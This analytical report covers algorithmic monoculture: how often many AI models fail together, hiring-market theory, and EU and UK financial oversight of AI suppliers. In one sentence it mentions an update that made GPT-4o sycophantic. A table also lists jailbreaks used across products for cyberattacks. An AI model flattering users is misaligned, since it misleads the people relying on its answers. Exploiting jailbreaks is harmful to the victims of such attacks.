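Comparing models two at a time does not show how often all the models in a group fail at once. In the following example, models A, B and C each get two of four questions wrong.

| Question | First group: models that are wrong | Second group: models that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | None |

In each group, any two models are both wrong on exactly one question, so every pair has an error correlation of 0. Yet all three models in the first group get question 1 wrong, while the second group has no question that every model gets wrong. A deployer using the first group would get question 1 wrong whichever model it trusted, and no voting rule would help.

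Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 developers all fail on the same problem. On 330 problems from competition mathematics, every model was wrong on 17, or 5.2%. The best single model was right on 83.6% of the problems. A deployer that always knew which model to trust would have been right on 94.8%, and no method of choosing among the models' answers could do better. A standard statistical model that used only the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail together on 2.1% of the problems, but the actual rate was about two and a half times as high.

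The figure is uncertain because it depends on so few problems. Chen estimates that the true rate is between 3.0% and 8.1%, and a few grading mistakes could change the figure noticeably. Chen already had to re-grade all the answers after finding that the original grading program misgraded wordy models. An earlier version of the analysis also used the wrong type of correlation and concluded that the models failed together 32 times as often as predicted. All 18 models that Chen tested failed on five of 63 difficult programming problems, which points in the same direction but is an even smaller sample.

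Question format made a large difference. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions twice, first with answer options and then without. For each question with options, at least one model answered correctly, but without options every model failed on the same 10 questions. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the difference. If 50 models guess at random among four options, at least one is almost certain to be right. Many deployers ask models to write text or code, not to choose from a list, so multiple-choice tests probably underestimate how often every available model would fail.

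### Similar models or hard questions?

Suppose that half the questions on a test are easy, and two models always get them right. On the hard half, each model is wrong 40% of the time, and one model's failure on a hard question doesn't help predict whether the other fails. Each model is therefore wrong on 20% of the whole test. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions. Instead, both are wrong on 8%, which gives an error correlation of 0.25. This correlation comes entirely from the test's mix of easy and hard questions, although it could look like a sign that the models have something else in common.

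Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that much of the earlier evidence may have this explanation. Two of the authors were revisiting their own field's findings. Garg had worked on the study with Kim, and Raghavan was a co-author of the 2021 paper that applied the idea of monoculture to algorithms. They borrowed a method from psychological testing called item response theory, in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

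Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how strongly the question separates able models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. The researchers treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method could also account for especially tempting wrong options.

Applying the method to the Helm and Hugging Face data removed much of the apparent similarity. For some pairs, a strongly positive correlation became slightly negative. This does not necessarily refute the earlier studies, because the method can miss real similarity, as the paper demonstrates. The method estimates how hard each question is only from the models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, it classifies the questions in that blind spot as hard and detects no remaining similarity.

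Jo and colleagues first applied the method only to the OpenAI models on Helm, which probably have much in common, and found hardly any correlation between them. When they added other developers' models, which got some of the same questions right, the correlation between the OpenAI models reappeared. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

The researchers could not tell whether the models on Helm were a monoculture. On Hugging Face, they found two clusters of models. The clusters seemed to follow where the models came from, such as a shared family or contributor, and did not correspond to strengths in particular subjects. The researchers concluded that these models shared some mistakes for reasons other than the difficulty of the questions.

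The best baseline depends on what someone wants to know. A hospital choosing a backup model needs to know how often both models will be wrong about its patients, regardless of how hard those patients are to diagnose. A regulator considering whether deployers should spread their business across more developers needs to allow for difficulty, because a wider choice of developers will not help with cases that are hard for any model anyone could build at present.

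People can provide another baseline, because if doctors get a case right and every model gets it wrong, the case is not simply hard. Toups and colleagues compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The models succeeded or failed together more often than the baseline predicted on darker skin, and slightly less often on lighter skin. The dermatologists' judgements showed no such racial disparity. Two doctors are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the models shared a problem with darker skin that the difficulty of the images doesn't fully explain.

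### From test questions to failures in use

In the tests, every model usually receives the same instructions, but deployers write their own, which can make their results differ even if they use the same model. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) examined 50 language models to compare two opposite worries. One is monoculture. The other, which it calls model multiplicity, is that many models do a task about equally well but decide individual cases so differently that a person's result depends on which model assesses them. The results fell between the two, since the models were similar but different wordings of the instructions produced some variety. Tests with identical instructions may therefore overestimate how often separate deployers would fail on the same cases.

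Models may also agree because they are right. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 employers, each ranking the applicants with a model chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers had instead ranked applicants at random, without a model, only about 0.3% would have got none. But some of the applicants who got no interview were probably a poor match for the job, so we cannot treat the whole 20% as a shared mistake.

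The effects of similar choices also depend on how other people and companies react to them. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents each chose one of 20 carriers every day. On the first day, up to 38 of 50 agents running on OpenAI's models chose the same carrier, which was also the most frequent first choice of agents running on models from Anthropic and Google. The carrier could not handle so many loads and raised its price, so demand spread out as agents began to try cheaper carriers that had no customer ratings yet. Splitting the agents among the three developers' models had no clearly detectable effect on how concentrated the market became.

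People who use a model may also ignore its mistakes. Spiro checked whether forecasters on Metaculus moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using 179 questions open both before and after it. Their forecasts did move that way, but only about as much as one would expect from people learning more about the events. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence. Its forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason than a typical user to follow them.

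How often deployers fail together also depends on the cases they handle. Test designers choose questions hard enough to separate good models from weak ones, whereas a bank's customers may mostly ask routine questions that every model answers correctly. A researcher therefore can't use the 5.2% of mathematics problems that all 67 models got wrong to estimate the share of loan applications that every lender's model would get wrong. Measuring that share would require the lenders' combined records and a way to tell which decisions were mistakes.

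Toups and colleagues came closer than most to studying failures in real use, because they tested products that companies were selling. But they did not know what data or models the products were built on, or which organisations used them. Toups told Stanford HAI that this prevented the team from finding out how the failures had affected people's lives.

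## Is monoculture harmful on balance?

Organisations usually share a model because it works better than anything they could manage alone. Monoculture is therefore harmful on balance only if the harm from the overlap in mistakes outweighs the benefit of the extra accuracy. Most theoretical research on this trade-off uses hiring as its example.

### How a better algorithm can leave both firms worse off

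In their 2021 paper, Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Any given candidate would be worth the same to either firm, but neither firm knows how much. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human reviewer or with a more accurate algorithm. The two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, while the algorithm produces the same ranking for both firms if both use it. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

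Suppose, using invented figures, that one candidate is worth 10 and two are worth nothing. The algorithm ranks the good candidate first 90% of the time and last otherwise. A reviewer ranks the good candidate first 80% of the time and last otherwise. If both firms use the algorithm, they both miss the good candidate 10% of the time, so their hires are worth 9 in total on average. If each firm uses its own reviewer, they both miss the good candidate only when both reviewers rank that candidate last, which happens 4% of the time, so the average total rises to 9.6.

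| | Firm B uses the algorithm | Firm B uses a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A uses the algorithm | A 4.5, B 4.5 | A 5.4, B 4.4 |
| Firm A uses a reviewer | A 4.4, B 5.4 | A 4.8, B 4.8 |

The 5.4 is an average of two cases. When Firm A hires first, it gets the good candidate 90% of the time. When it hires second, it gets the good candidate only if B's reviewer made a mistake and the algorithm did not, which happens 18% of the time.

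Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. If its rival uses a reviewer, it gets 5.4 with the algorithm instead of 4.8, and if its rival uses the algorithm, it gets 4.5 instead of 4.4. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm and get 4.5 each, although each would get 4.8 if neither did. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower when each picks the best route for themselves.

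With these figures, both firms choose the algorithm and end up worse off than with their reviewers only if it misses the good candidate between 4% and about 11% of the time. At higher miss rates, at least one firm will keep its reviewer, and at lower rates, both firms are better off sharing the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the reviewers are, some algorithm more accurate than them will have this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate evaluators disagree about who is best, each one's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

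Earlier warnings about monoculture rested on the assumption that a shared algorithm improves decisions in normal times but fails badly when conditions change. This result shows that it can make decisions worse even in normal times. Such a loss might be hard to notice because it involves no dramatic failure.

### Overlooking good candidates and hiring bad ones

A second illustration gives the opposite result. The candidates are now worth 10, 9 and 0, and an evaluator has a 10% chance of ranking the worst one first while keeping the other two in the right order. With a shared ranking, the firms hire both good candidates 90% of the time, for a total of 19, and the best and worst candidates the other 10%, for a total of 10. The average is 18.1. With two independent rankings of the same quality, the firms avoid the worst candidate only if neither evaluator makes the mistake, which happens 81%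 of the time. The average falls to 17.29.

The results differ because the evaluators make different kinds of mistakes. A second evaluator gives good candidates another chance if evaluators sometimes overlook them, but it also gives bad candidates another chance if they sometimes fool evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan's first condition fails in this example. When the two evaluators disagree, each one's first choice is worth 5 on average and its second choice is worth 9.5, so the firm that hires second should keep to the shared ranking.

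Kleinberg and Raghavan knew that their result depends on how ranking errors are modeled. In one standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

The kind of error firms make matters even more in a large market. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models many firms, each of which makes offers to everyone whose estimated value is above a common bar. If the firms judge independently, an applicant needs only one estimate above the bar, so the applicant's highest estimate determines whether they get an offer. When very large errors are rare enough, each applicant's highest estimate is too high by about the same amount, so the best applicants still rank highest. The firms then hire almost only the best applicants, even if each firm's own judgement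 is poor.

When very large errors are more common, the highest of many estimates mostly reflects luck. Peng and Garg (2024) showed in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* that a large group of colleges judging independently would then effectively admit students at random. Whether independent judgement is better than a shared model therefore depends on how often evaluators badly overrate someone, which we can't determine from mathematics alone.

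### How large the loss can be

The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated were small. In one example with three candidates, the hires were worth about 4% less when both firms used the algorithm than when both used reviewers. In an example with three firms, each firm got 0.551 instead of 0.552. Peng and Garg found that the gap could be much larger with many firms, but in their model of monoculture the firms must use the shared ranking.

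In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) allowed any number of firms to choose among private and shared rankings, and proved that the best possible total is at most twice what the firms achieve when each chooses selfishly. (This is Robert Kleinberg. Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.)

This is because each candidate whom a firm would hire under the best possible arrangement falls into one of two cases when firms choose selfishly. Another firm may already have hired the candidate, so the candidate's value still counts towards the total. Otherwise the candidate is still available, and the firm could expect to do at least as well as in the best arrangement by switching to the ranking it would use there. If it has no reason to switch, it must already be doing at least that well. One of these two cases always accounts for at least half of the best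 possible total.

The proof requires every ranking to be at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If a ranking is biased, so that the right order may be only 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises from 2 to

1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

For instance, if the wrong order can be twice as likely as the right one, the limit is 5. If the bias is unrestricted, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

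The paper calls its answer "rather reassuring", but a guarantee that still allows firms to lose nearly half the possible value is not very reassuring by itself, although the example that comes close to this limit is highly artificial. The proof also assumes that no candidate has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan had allowed for workers who cost more than they produce, and found cases where the total value is negative when both firms use the algorithm, even though a positive total is possible. Lending may be closer to this, because a borrower who defaults costs the lender money.

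### Systemic exclusion

These calculations count only what the firms gain. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, consider the people the firms turn away. They begin by claiming that an arbitrary decision, meaning one that does not serve the decision-maker's own aims, does not in itself wrong anyone. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but applicants have no general right to a sensible employer, and other managers will have different quirks.

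The moral problem arises when one algorithm replaces a thousand managers, because its quirks can keep the same qualified people out of much of a field. Common fairness tests may not reveal this. They check, for example, whether an algorithm wrongly rejects men and women equally often, and an algorithm can pass such a test while misjudging the same individuals every time.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* calls such an algorithm a bottleneck, a term from Joseph Fishkin's theory of equal opportunity. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. The paper cites a finding that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies use the same service to screen CVs. They may not all reject the same people, since a vendor can adapt its system to each client. But the paper argues that society should loosen severe bottlenecks even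 if the test is accurate and has a good justification.

In this argument, whether the same people keep missing out matters more than the number of algorithms. The paper describes an imagined society in which a single algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and leaves out a different 1% each year, so everyone has many chances. A society with hundreds of different algorithms that all favour the same small group would be worse.

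Separate models can also give an applicant fewer real chances than they seem to. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers several models that learn from the same data. If the data include nobody from a small but qualified group, every model may reject that group, so an applicant from it could apply to ten lenders with ten different models and effectively have only one chance. If the group makes up one in 1,000 people, a random sample of 1,000 records would include none of them 37% of the time, and a sample of 5,000 would miss them 0.7% of the time.

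### Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture

Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden published a defence of monoculture five years after the paper that first worked out its harm. They examine three objections to monoculture, about exclusion, people's control over their own prospects, and information.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that even if all firms use the same ranking, one may hire an applicant whom another rejected. Once the first firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up becomes the next firm's favourite. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without work whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, though a shared algorithm may change which ten.

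Whether monoculture makes the exclusion of a whole social group more likely may depend on how the available algorithms rank that group. One algorithm could easily be biased against a group, whereas 90 algorithms are unlikely to share the same bias. But Hedden and Raghavan argue that when firms use different algorithms, people can miss out without being at the bottom of any ranking. Someone whom all 90 algorithms rank second gets nothing if each has a different favourite. Sharing an algorithm may well be worse if every available one ranks some group at the very bottom. If none of them does, separate algorithms could exclude a group that a shared one would not. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect.

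Another version of the objection is that a fixed shared algorithm seems to make each candidate's chance of selection either 0 or 1, while a variety of algorithms gives most candidates a chance in between. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires intermediate chances when some candidates are better qualified. Even if it does, giving two candidates chances of 1 and 0 is closer to an ideal of 0.9 and 0.1 than giving them 0.5 each.

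They also don't accept that monoculture must leave the same people jobless every year. Any decent algorithm would account for new qualifications and recent work, and separate algorithms can also leave the same person jobless every year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its first choice. B is left without a job, and this doesn't change if both rankings reverse the next year.

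The argument about numbers is correct for jobs, but it doesn't apply to earlier stages of hiring. When Kim and colleagues simulated employers who ranked applicants with language models, about a fifth of applicants got no interview. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview can be useful practice or encouragement, but think it is usually worth little without a job. Monoculture also has an advantage for successful applicants. In Peng and Garg's model, everyone who gets a job gets their first choice, because an applicant with a high score has the same high score at every firm. Monoculture would therefore give some applicants a better chance of their first choice but a worse chance of any job.

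The objection about control takes two opposite forms. If people get the same score everywhere, they may be unable to learn from a rejection and do better elsewhere. If everyone faces the same test, people may learn to beat it without becoming better at the job. Hedden and Raghavan consider neither form decisive, because a good shared algorithm would respond to people's efforts and applicants can also learn to beat one firm's own test. Variety also rewards people who can afford to apply more widely. Peng and Garg cite figures showing that US applicants who sent 15 or more college applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

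Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about information more convincing. Independent evaluators together have more information than any one of them. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. Firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did slightly better still. This suggests that the harm comes from losing information, so sharing a model causes it only when the model is based on less information than the separate evaluators had together.

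Hedden and Raghavan also concede that a monoculture may explore too little, which they call "perhaps the most compelling" objection. If a good candidate starts badly by chance, a system that always picks whoever currently looks best may never try that candidate again. With separate systems, each has its own chance to discover the candidate. They prove that, in a choice between two options, separate groups of users identify the better one more often than a single group does, given enough time. Variety still had an advantage in their simulations of hiring, even though competition there forces firms to try many different people.

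They offer several replies to the objection about information. Human evaluators aren't independent either, since many overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. Online platforms already experiment. A firm can also profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals' algorithm overlooks. Finally, a shared algorithm could combine the information from all the separate algorithms.

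But Hedden and Raghavan admit that combining them may not be practical. Asking every hiring manager for an opinion, for example, could defeat the purpose of automating the decision. This concession is important for base models because a bank that replaces its own credit model with a widely used base model may lose the information about local borrowers that the old model captured.

Their reply on exclusion depends on there being a fixed number of places, each of which only one person can fill. They think lending is roughly similar because lenders have a limited amount to lend. Their reply is less convincing for loans than for jobs, since a bank that finds more good borrowers can often raise more money. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later research. In medicine, correctly diagnosing one patient normally takes nothing from another, so a blind spot shared by every hospital increases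 the total number of mistakes.

### Outages, attacks and market shocks

Hedden and Raghavan analyse decisions about individuals, so their conclusions don't automatically extend to outages, attacks or market shocks. The argument about a fixed number of places fails for outages, because another firm can hire a good applicant whom the first firm rejects, but no hospital gains a booking system when another hospital loses its own.

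The hiring studies mostly compare averages, which also leave out much of what makes an outage dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so ten failures on the same day do 100 times as much harm as one. For the hundred organisations whose AI each fails on 1% of days, the average daily harm would be about 2 with unrelated models and 100 with a shared one, although the average number of failures is the same. Even if the shared model failed half as often, the harm would still be 50.

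If harm grew only in proportion to the number of failures, however, a shared model that failed half as often would do half as much harm. Whether monoculture is harmful on balance may therefore depend less on the shared model's accuracy than on whether organisations in a sector need to stand in for one another when one fails.

Combining several models could correct some shared blind spots, but it could make outages worse. If a system needs all ten of its models to be running, and each is unavailable 1% of the time independently of the others, the system is unavailable almost 10% of the time. The system could avoid this by continuing to work when some models are unavailable.

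Attacks differ from hiring mistakes because an attacker searches for a weakness and chooses when to use it. One of the combined algorithms that Hedden and Raghavan describe gives each candidate the highest score that any of its components gives. An attacker would need to fool only one component to get a high score. Averaging the components' scores would make the algorithm harder to manipulate, but a successful attack would still work on every organisation that used the algorithm.

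The argument that firms profit from independent information works better for financial markets. When a false report leads many similar AI traders to sell, an investor who knows the report is false can buy cheaply and help stop the fall. Ross and colleagues simulated a market without such investors. Real markets have them, but these investors may not have enough money or be willing to buy while the price is still falling.

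The same incentive is weaker for outages. A bank that pays for a second, unrelated model may win customers while its rivals are down, but part of the benefit goes to other people, such as shopkeepers who can still receive payments from the bank's customers. The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that selfish choices lose at most half the possible value does not cover benefits to others, because it counts only the value of the people the firms hire.

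## What can regulators already do about dependence on a few models?

Without regulation, banks will probably invest too little in protection against failures they share, because part of the benefit goes to others. Financial supervisors are better placed than most regulators to correct this, because in the European Union (EU) and the UK they can oversee both banks and some of their suppliers. But lawmakers designed these powers mainly for cloud computing, and the powers suit an outage much better than the same mistake occurring at many banks.

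### What supervisors know about AI suppliers

Some of the most detailed figures come from the UK, where the central bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, survey firms about AI every two years. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms listed their top three suppliers of cloud services and of AI models. The three most common answers made up 73% of answers for cloud services and 44% for models, up from 18% for models in 2022.

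The 2026 survey covered 196 firms. The three largest cloud suppliers had 79% of the reported cloud relationships, and the three largest suppliers of model APIs had 54% of the reported API relationships, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems, but 53% of those that firms rated most important. Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as essential and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

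Reliance on a few suppliers is probably growing, but the rise from 44% to 54% does not reliably show how fast. The 44% figure covers suppliers of any kind of model, at a time when base models accounted for only 17% of firms' AI uses. The 54% figure covers models that firms reach through an API, and more firms answered.

Neither figure shows how many firms would fail together. Suppose 100 banks get all their models from the same three developers, so the top three suppliers have 100% of the market. If every bank can switch between the three at any time, an outage at one developer would do little harm. If each bank uses only one developer and has no backup, the same outage would stop about a third of the banks.

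The surveys may also miss base models inside products that firms buy. Firms in the 2024 survey expected "embedded or 'hidden' models" to be among the fastest-growing risks. Authorities elsewhere have similar difficulties. InfoCom's *Οι ρυθμιστές κρούουν τον κώδωνα του κινδύνου για την ΤΝ στις τράπεζες* (2025) reported that the Financial Stability Board found that monitoring was at a very early stage, with no agreed definition of AI, data that were hard to compare between countries, and no easy way to judge how critical a service was to a firm.

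Ten respondents to the UK's 2026 survey ran 62% of the AI systems that firms rated most important. Supervisors could judge the danger much better by asking those ten which base models they use, and what would stop working without those models, than by looking at market shares.

Relying on large suppliers also has advantages. About a fifth of cyber incidents at euro area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside suppliers, according to ECB figures reported in CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). But the ECB also noted that large suppliers often have privileged access to the AI models that are best at cybersecurity, and know how to use them. A bank that left such a supplier to reduce its dependence might become easier to attack.

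### Shared models and AI share prices

Financial authorities often warn about two different dangers as "AI risk". Banks that lent to AI companies can suffer if those companies' shares or debts lose value, even if the banks use no AI. There is also a danger that many banks rely on the same model and all fail together, which can happen while AI companies are thriving.

In a survey published in November 2026 by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. Mint (2026) reports that there were 23 respondents, so 87% was 20 people. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that they pointed to cyberattacks, complicated financing and the chance that AI companies' earnings would disappoint, so the survey is poor evidence that market participants are worried about sharing models.

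Most of the attention goes to the financial danger. In June, the *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, listed the sustainability of AI investment among the main pressure points. The accompanying press release, *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026), warned that AI companies increasingly finance themselves with borrowed money. In November, the European Central Bank cautioned that AI companies' share prices depend on "ambitious earnings expectations", according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). These warnings are about how AI companies are funded and valued, so they would apply even if every bank used a different model.

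The same institutions have also warned about shared models, usually more briefly. For example, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* in April 2025 that many firms could misjudge the same risk if widely used models had a common weakness. An ECB research paper of November 2026 on shared AI suppliers called for better data and stronger oversight of critical suppliers, EconoTimes reported. In the same month, the Bank of England cited outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for firms not to rely on a single supplier of critical software, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

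European authorities also warn that access to models could be lost for political reasons. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) said in July 2026 that the concentration of leading AI companies outside the EU creates "strategic dependency and geopolitical risks", according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). Lagarde, who also chairs the board, said in a speech on 30 September that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already used generative AI, The Brussels Times reported. She named export controls as one way they could lose access.

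The authorities are less certain about trading. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that reliance on AI models could produce herd-like behaviour, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. He added that AI agents acting for bank customers could speed up a bank run by moving money faster than existing safeguards allow for. But a year earlier, his colleague Lisa Cook said in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025) that generative AI in trading could make markets either more or less stable.

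Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* reports that traders built on language models were less coordinated but more unpredictable in simulations published by the ECB. Ross and colleagues had found that such models made correlated trades, so the result may depend heavily on how researchers set up the market. Supervisors have much stronger grounds to prepare for outages, which have already happened.

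### How the EU oversees critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage their technology risks, and lets European authorities oversee the most important technology suppliers.

The process begins with each firm keeping a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and reporting it to its supervisor. If a service supports a critical or important function, the register also covers the subcontractors that the service depends on. A bank might therefore have to list the developer of a base model inside a product it bought, if the product's maker tells the bank about the model.

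Three EU authorities, one each for banking, insurance and securities markets, use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider what would happen to financial services if a supplier failed on a large scale, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. The supplier has six weeks to respond before the authorities make a final decision. Financial firms in the EU can keep using a critical supplier based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months.

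One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's Lead Overseer. It can demand documents, investigate, and inspect the supplier's premises, but it can visit premises outside the EU only if the supplier agrees and the local authority does not object. If it finds a weakness, it issues recommendations, for example on security, the terms on which firms use the service, or subcontracting. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why it will not. The Lead Overseer can publicise a refusal if it finds the explanation unconvincing.

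The Lead Overseer can fine a supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection, but not one that merely rejects a recommendation. The fine can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A company with a turnover of €10 billion a year would pay at most about €274,000 a day, or €50 million over six months. A large supplier could easily afford this, since it is only about half a percent of annual turnover.

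Supervisors can put more pressure on a supplier through its customers. As a last resort, a national supervisor can require financial firms to suspend their use of the supplier until it has dealt with the risk, or to stop using it altogether. But this threat is probably least believable against the suppliers that firms depend on most, because cutting them off would cause the most disruption.

The authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. The 19 companies on it include the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank can use many base models through one of the designated cloud companies, so the authorities can examine the servers and connections involved. They have no comparable power over an independent developer that trains and updates the model.

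Even designation would not have kept Claude Fable 5 available to European banks in June 2026. A Lead Overseer could have asked Anthropic beforehand how the company would warn and help its customers if it had to cut them off, but the overseer could not have overruled the US government. DORA also requires firms to have plans for leaving the suppliers that support their critical functions, and in a case like this those plans would matter more than any power over the supplier.

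### How the UK's critical third parties regime works

In the UK, the Treasury, a government department, can designate a supplier as a critical third party if it believes a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consult the financial regulators and give the supplier a chance to respond.

The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA then supervise the supplier's services to financial firms. The supplier must identify the people, technology and other companies that those services depend on, test whether it could cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents to both regulators and customers. It must also plan for the orderly end of a service and control changes to it. The rule on changes could matter a great deal for AI. If OpenAI were a designated supplier and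 banks relied on GPT-4o, an update like the one that made the model sycophantic would fall within the regulators' remit.

The regulators can demand information, order an independent review, and direct a supplier to do something or stop doing it. If the supplier breaks the rules, they can criticise it publicly, or restrict or forbid its services to financial firms. They cannot fine it, so, like their EU counterparts, they would have to threaten a measure that would also hurt the banks.

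All this depends on the Treasury designating companies. In April 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the end of the year. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) still stressed the importance of putting the regime into operation. By then the law was three years old, and the regulators' rules had been in force for a year and a half.

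Supervisors can do a good deal without any designation, because they already regulate the banks. The Bank of England also expects resilience from other important technology suppliers, according to the trade association UK Finance. The Bank is considering adding AI scenarios to its security tests, in which specialists imitate real attackers. These scenarios would emphasise disruption that affects several firms at once and leaves them little time to respond. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, made a similar request of other countries as chair of the Financial Stability Board. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that the board wants authorities to strengthen recovery from a simultaneous disruption of several institutions.

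### Looking for shared mistakes

Both regimes focus on keeping services running and secure. A base model that is always available but wrongly rejects the same borrowers at every bank could pass most of their tests. A bank's supervisor can examine how the bank uses the model, but would not see the shared mistake by looking at one bank at a time.

EU banking law already contains a tool that comes closer. Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Under the Capital Requirements Directive, they must run these models at least once a year on the same hypothetical portfolios and report the results, which the European Banking Authority helps national supervisors to compare. Lawmakers recognised the danger of banks' models becoming too alike years before language models were used to assess loans. The directive tells supervisors to look for particularly low as well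 as particularly high diversity between banks' approaches, and not to correct a bank in a way that causes herd behaviour.

This comparison covers capital calculations, not decisions about individual customers. A supervisor could use its ordinary power to request information to run a similar comparison for lending, sending every bank the same thousand invented loan applications and counting those that all the banks reject. A high count would not prove that the banks share a mistake, because some of the applicants may be bad risks, but the supervisor would know which cases to examine.

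### The AI Act's rules on systemic risk

The EU's AI Act regulates developers directly, whatever industry their customers work in. It places extra duties on the developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which only very large training runs reach. The European Commission can also add a model because of its capabilities or reach. One of the criteria is whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

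The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million, six times the maximum under DORA.

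Whether these powers cover correlated failure depends on what "systemic risk" means. In finance, the term normally refers to a failure that spreads through the system or hits many institutions at once. The AI Act defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to things such as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

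Parts of this definition fit a monoculture well. The words about the value chain describe how one flaw in a base model reaches many products, and the law's introductory text mentions disruptions of critical sectors. The link to advanced capabilities fits less well, because a weak model can have an outage or a blind spot as easily as a strong one. The table gives a plausible reading of the definition for four kinds of failure.

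| Failure | Is it a systemic risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Criminals use one jailbreak on many products to carry out cyberattacks | Yes, if the attacks depend on the model's advanced abilities |
| Products built on one model give the same dangerous medical advice | Arguably, but less advanced models could make the same mistake |
| An outage stops every product that uses a model | Probably not, because the cause has nothing to do with the model's abilities |
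| Models from different developers make the same mistake | Hardly, because each developer assesses only its own models |

The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 points towards the narrower reading. Developers can follow it to show they comply with the law. They must always assess four risks: loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, which could include thousands of deployers failing together, but the code doesn't single this out.

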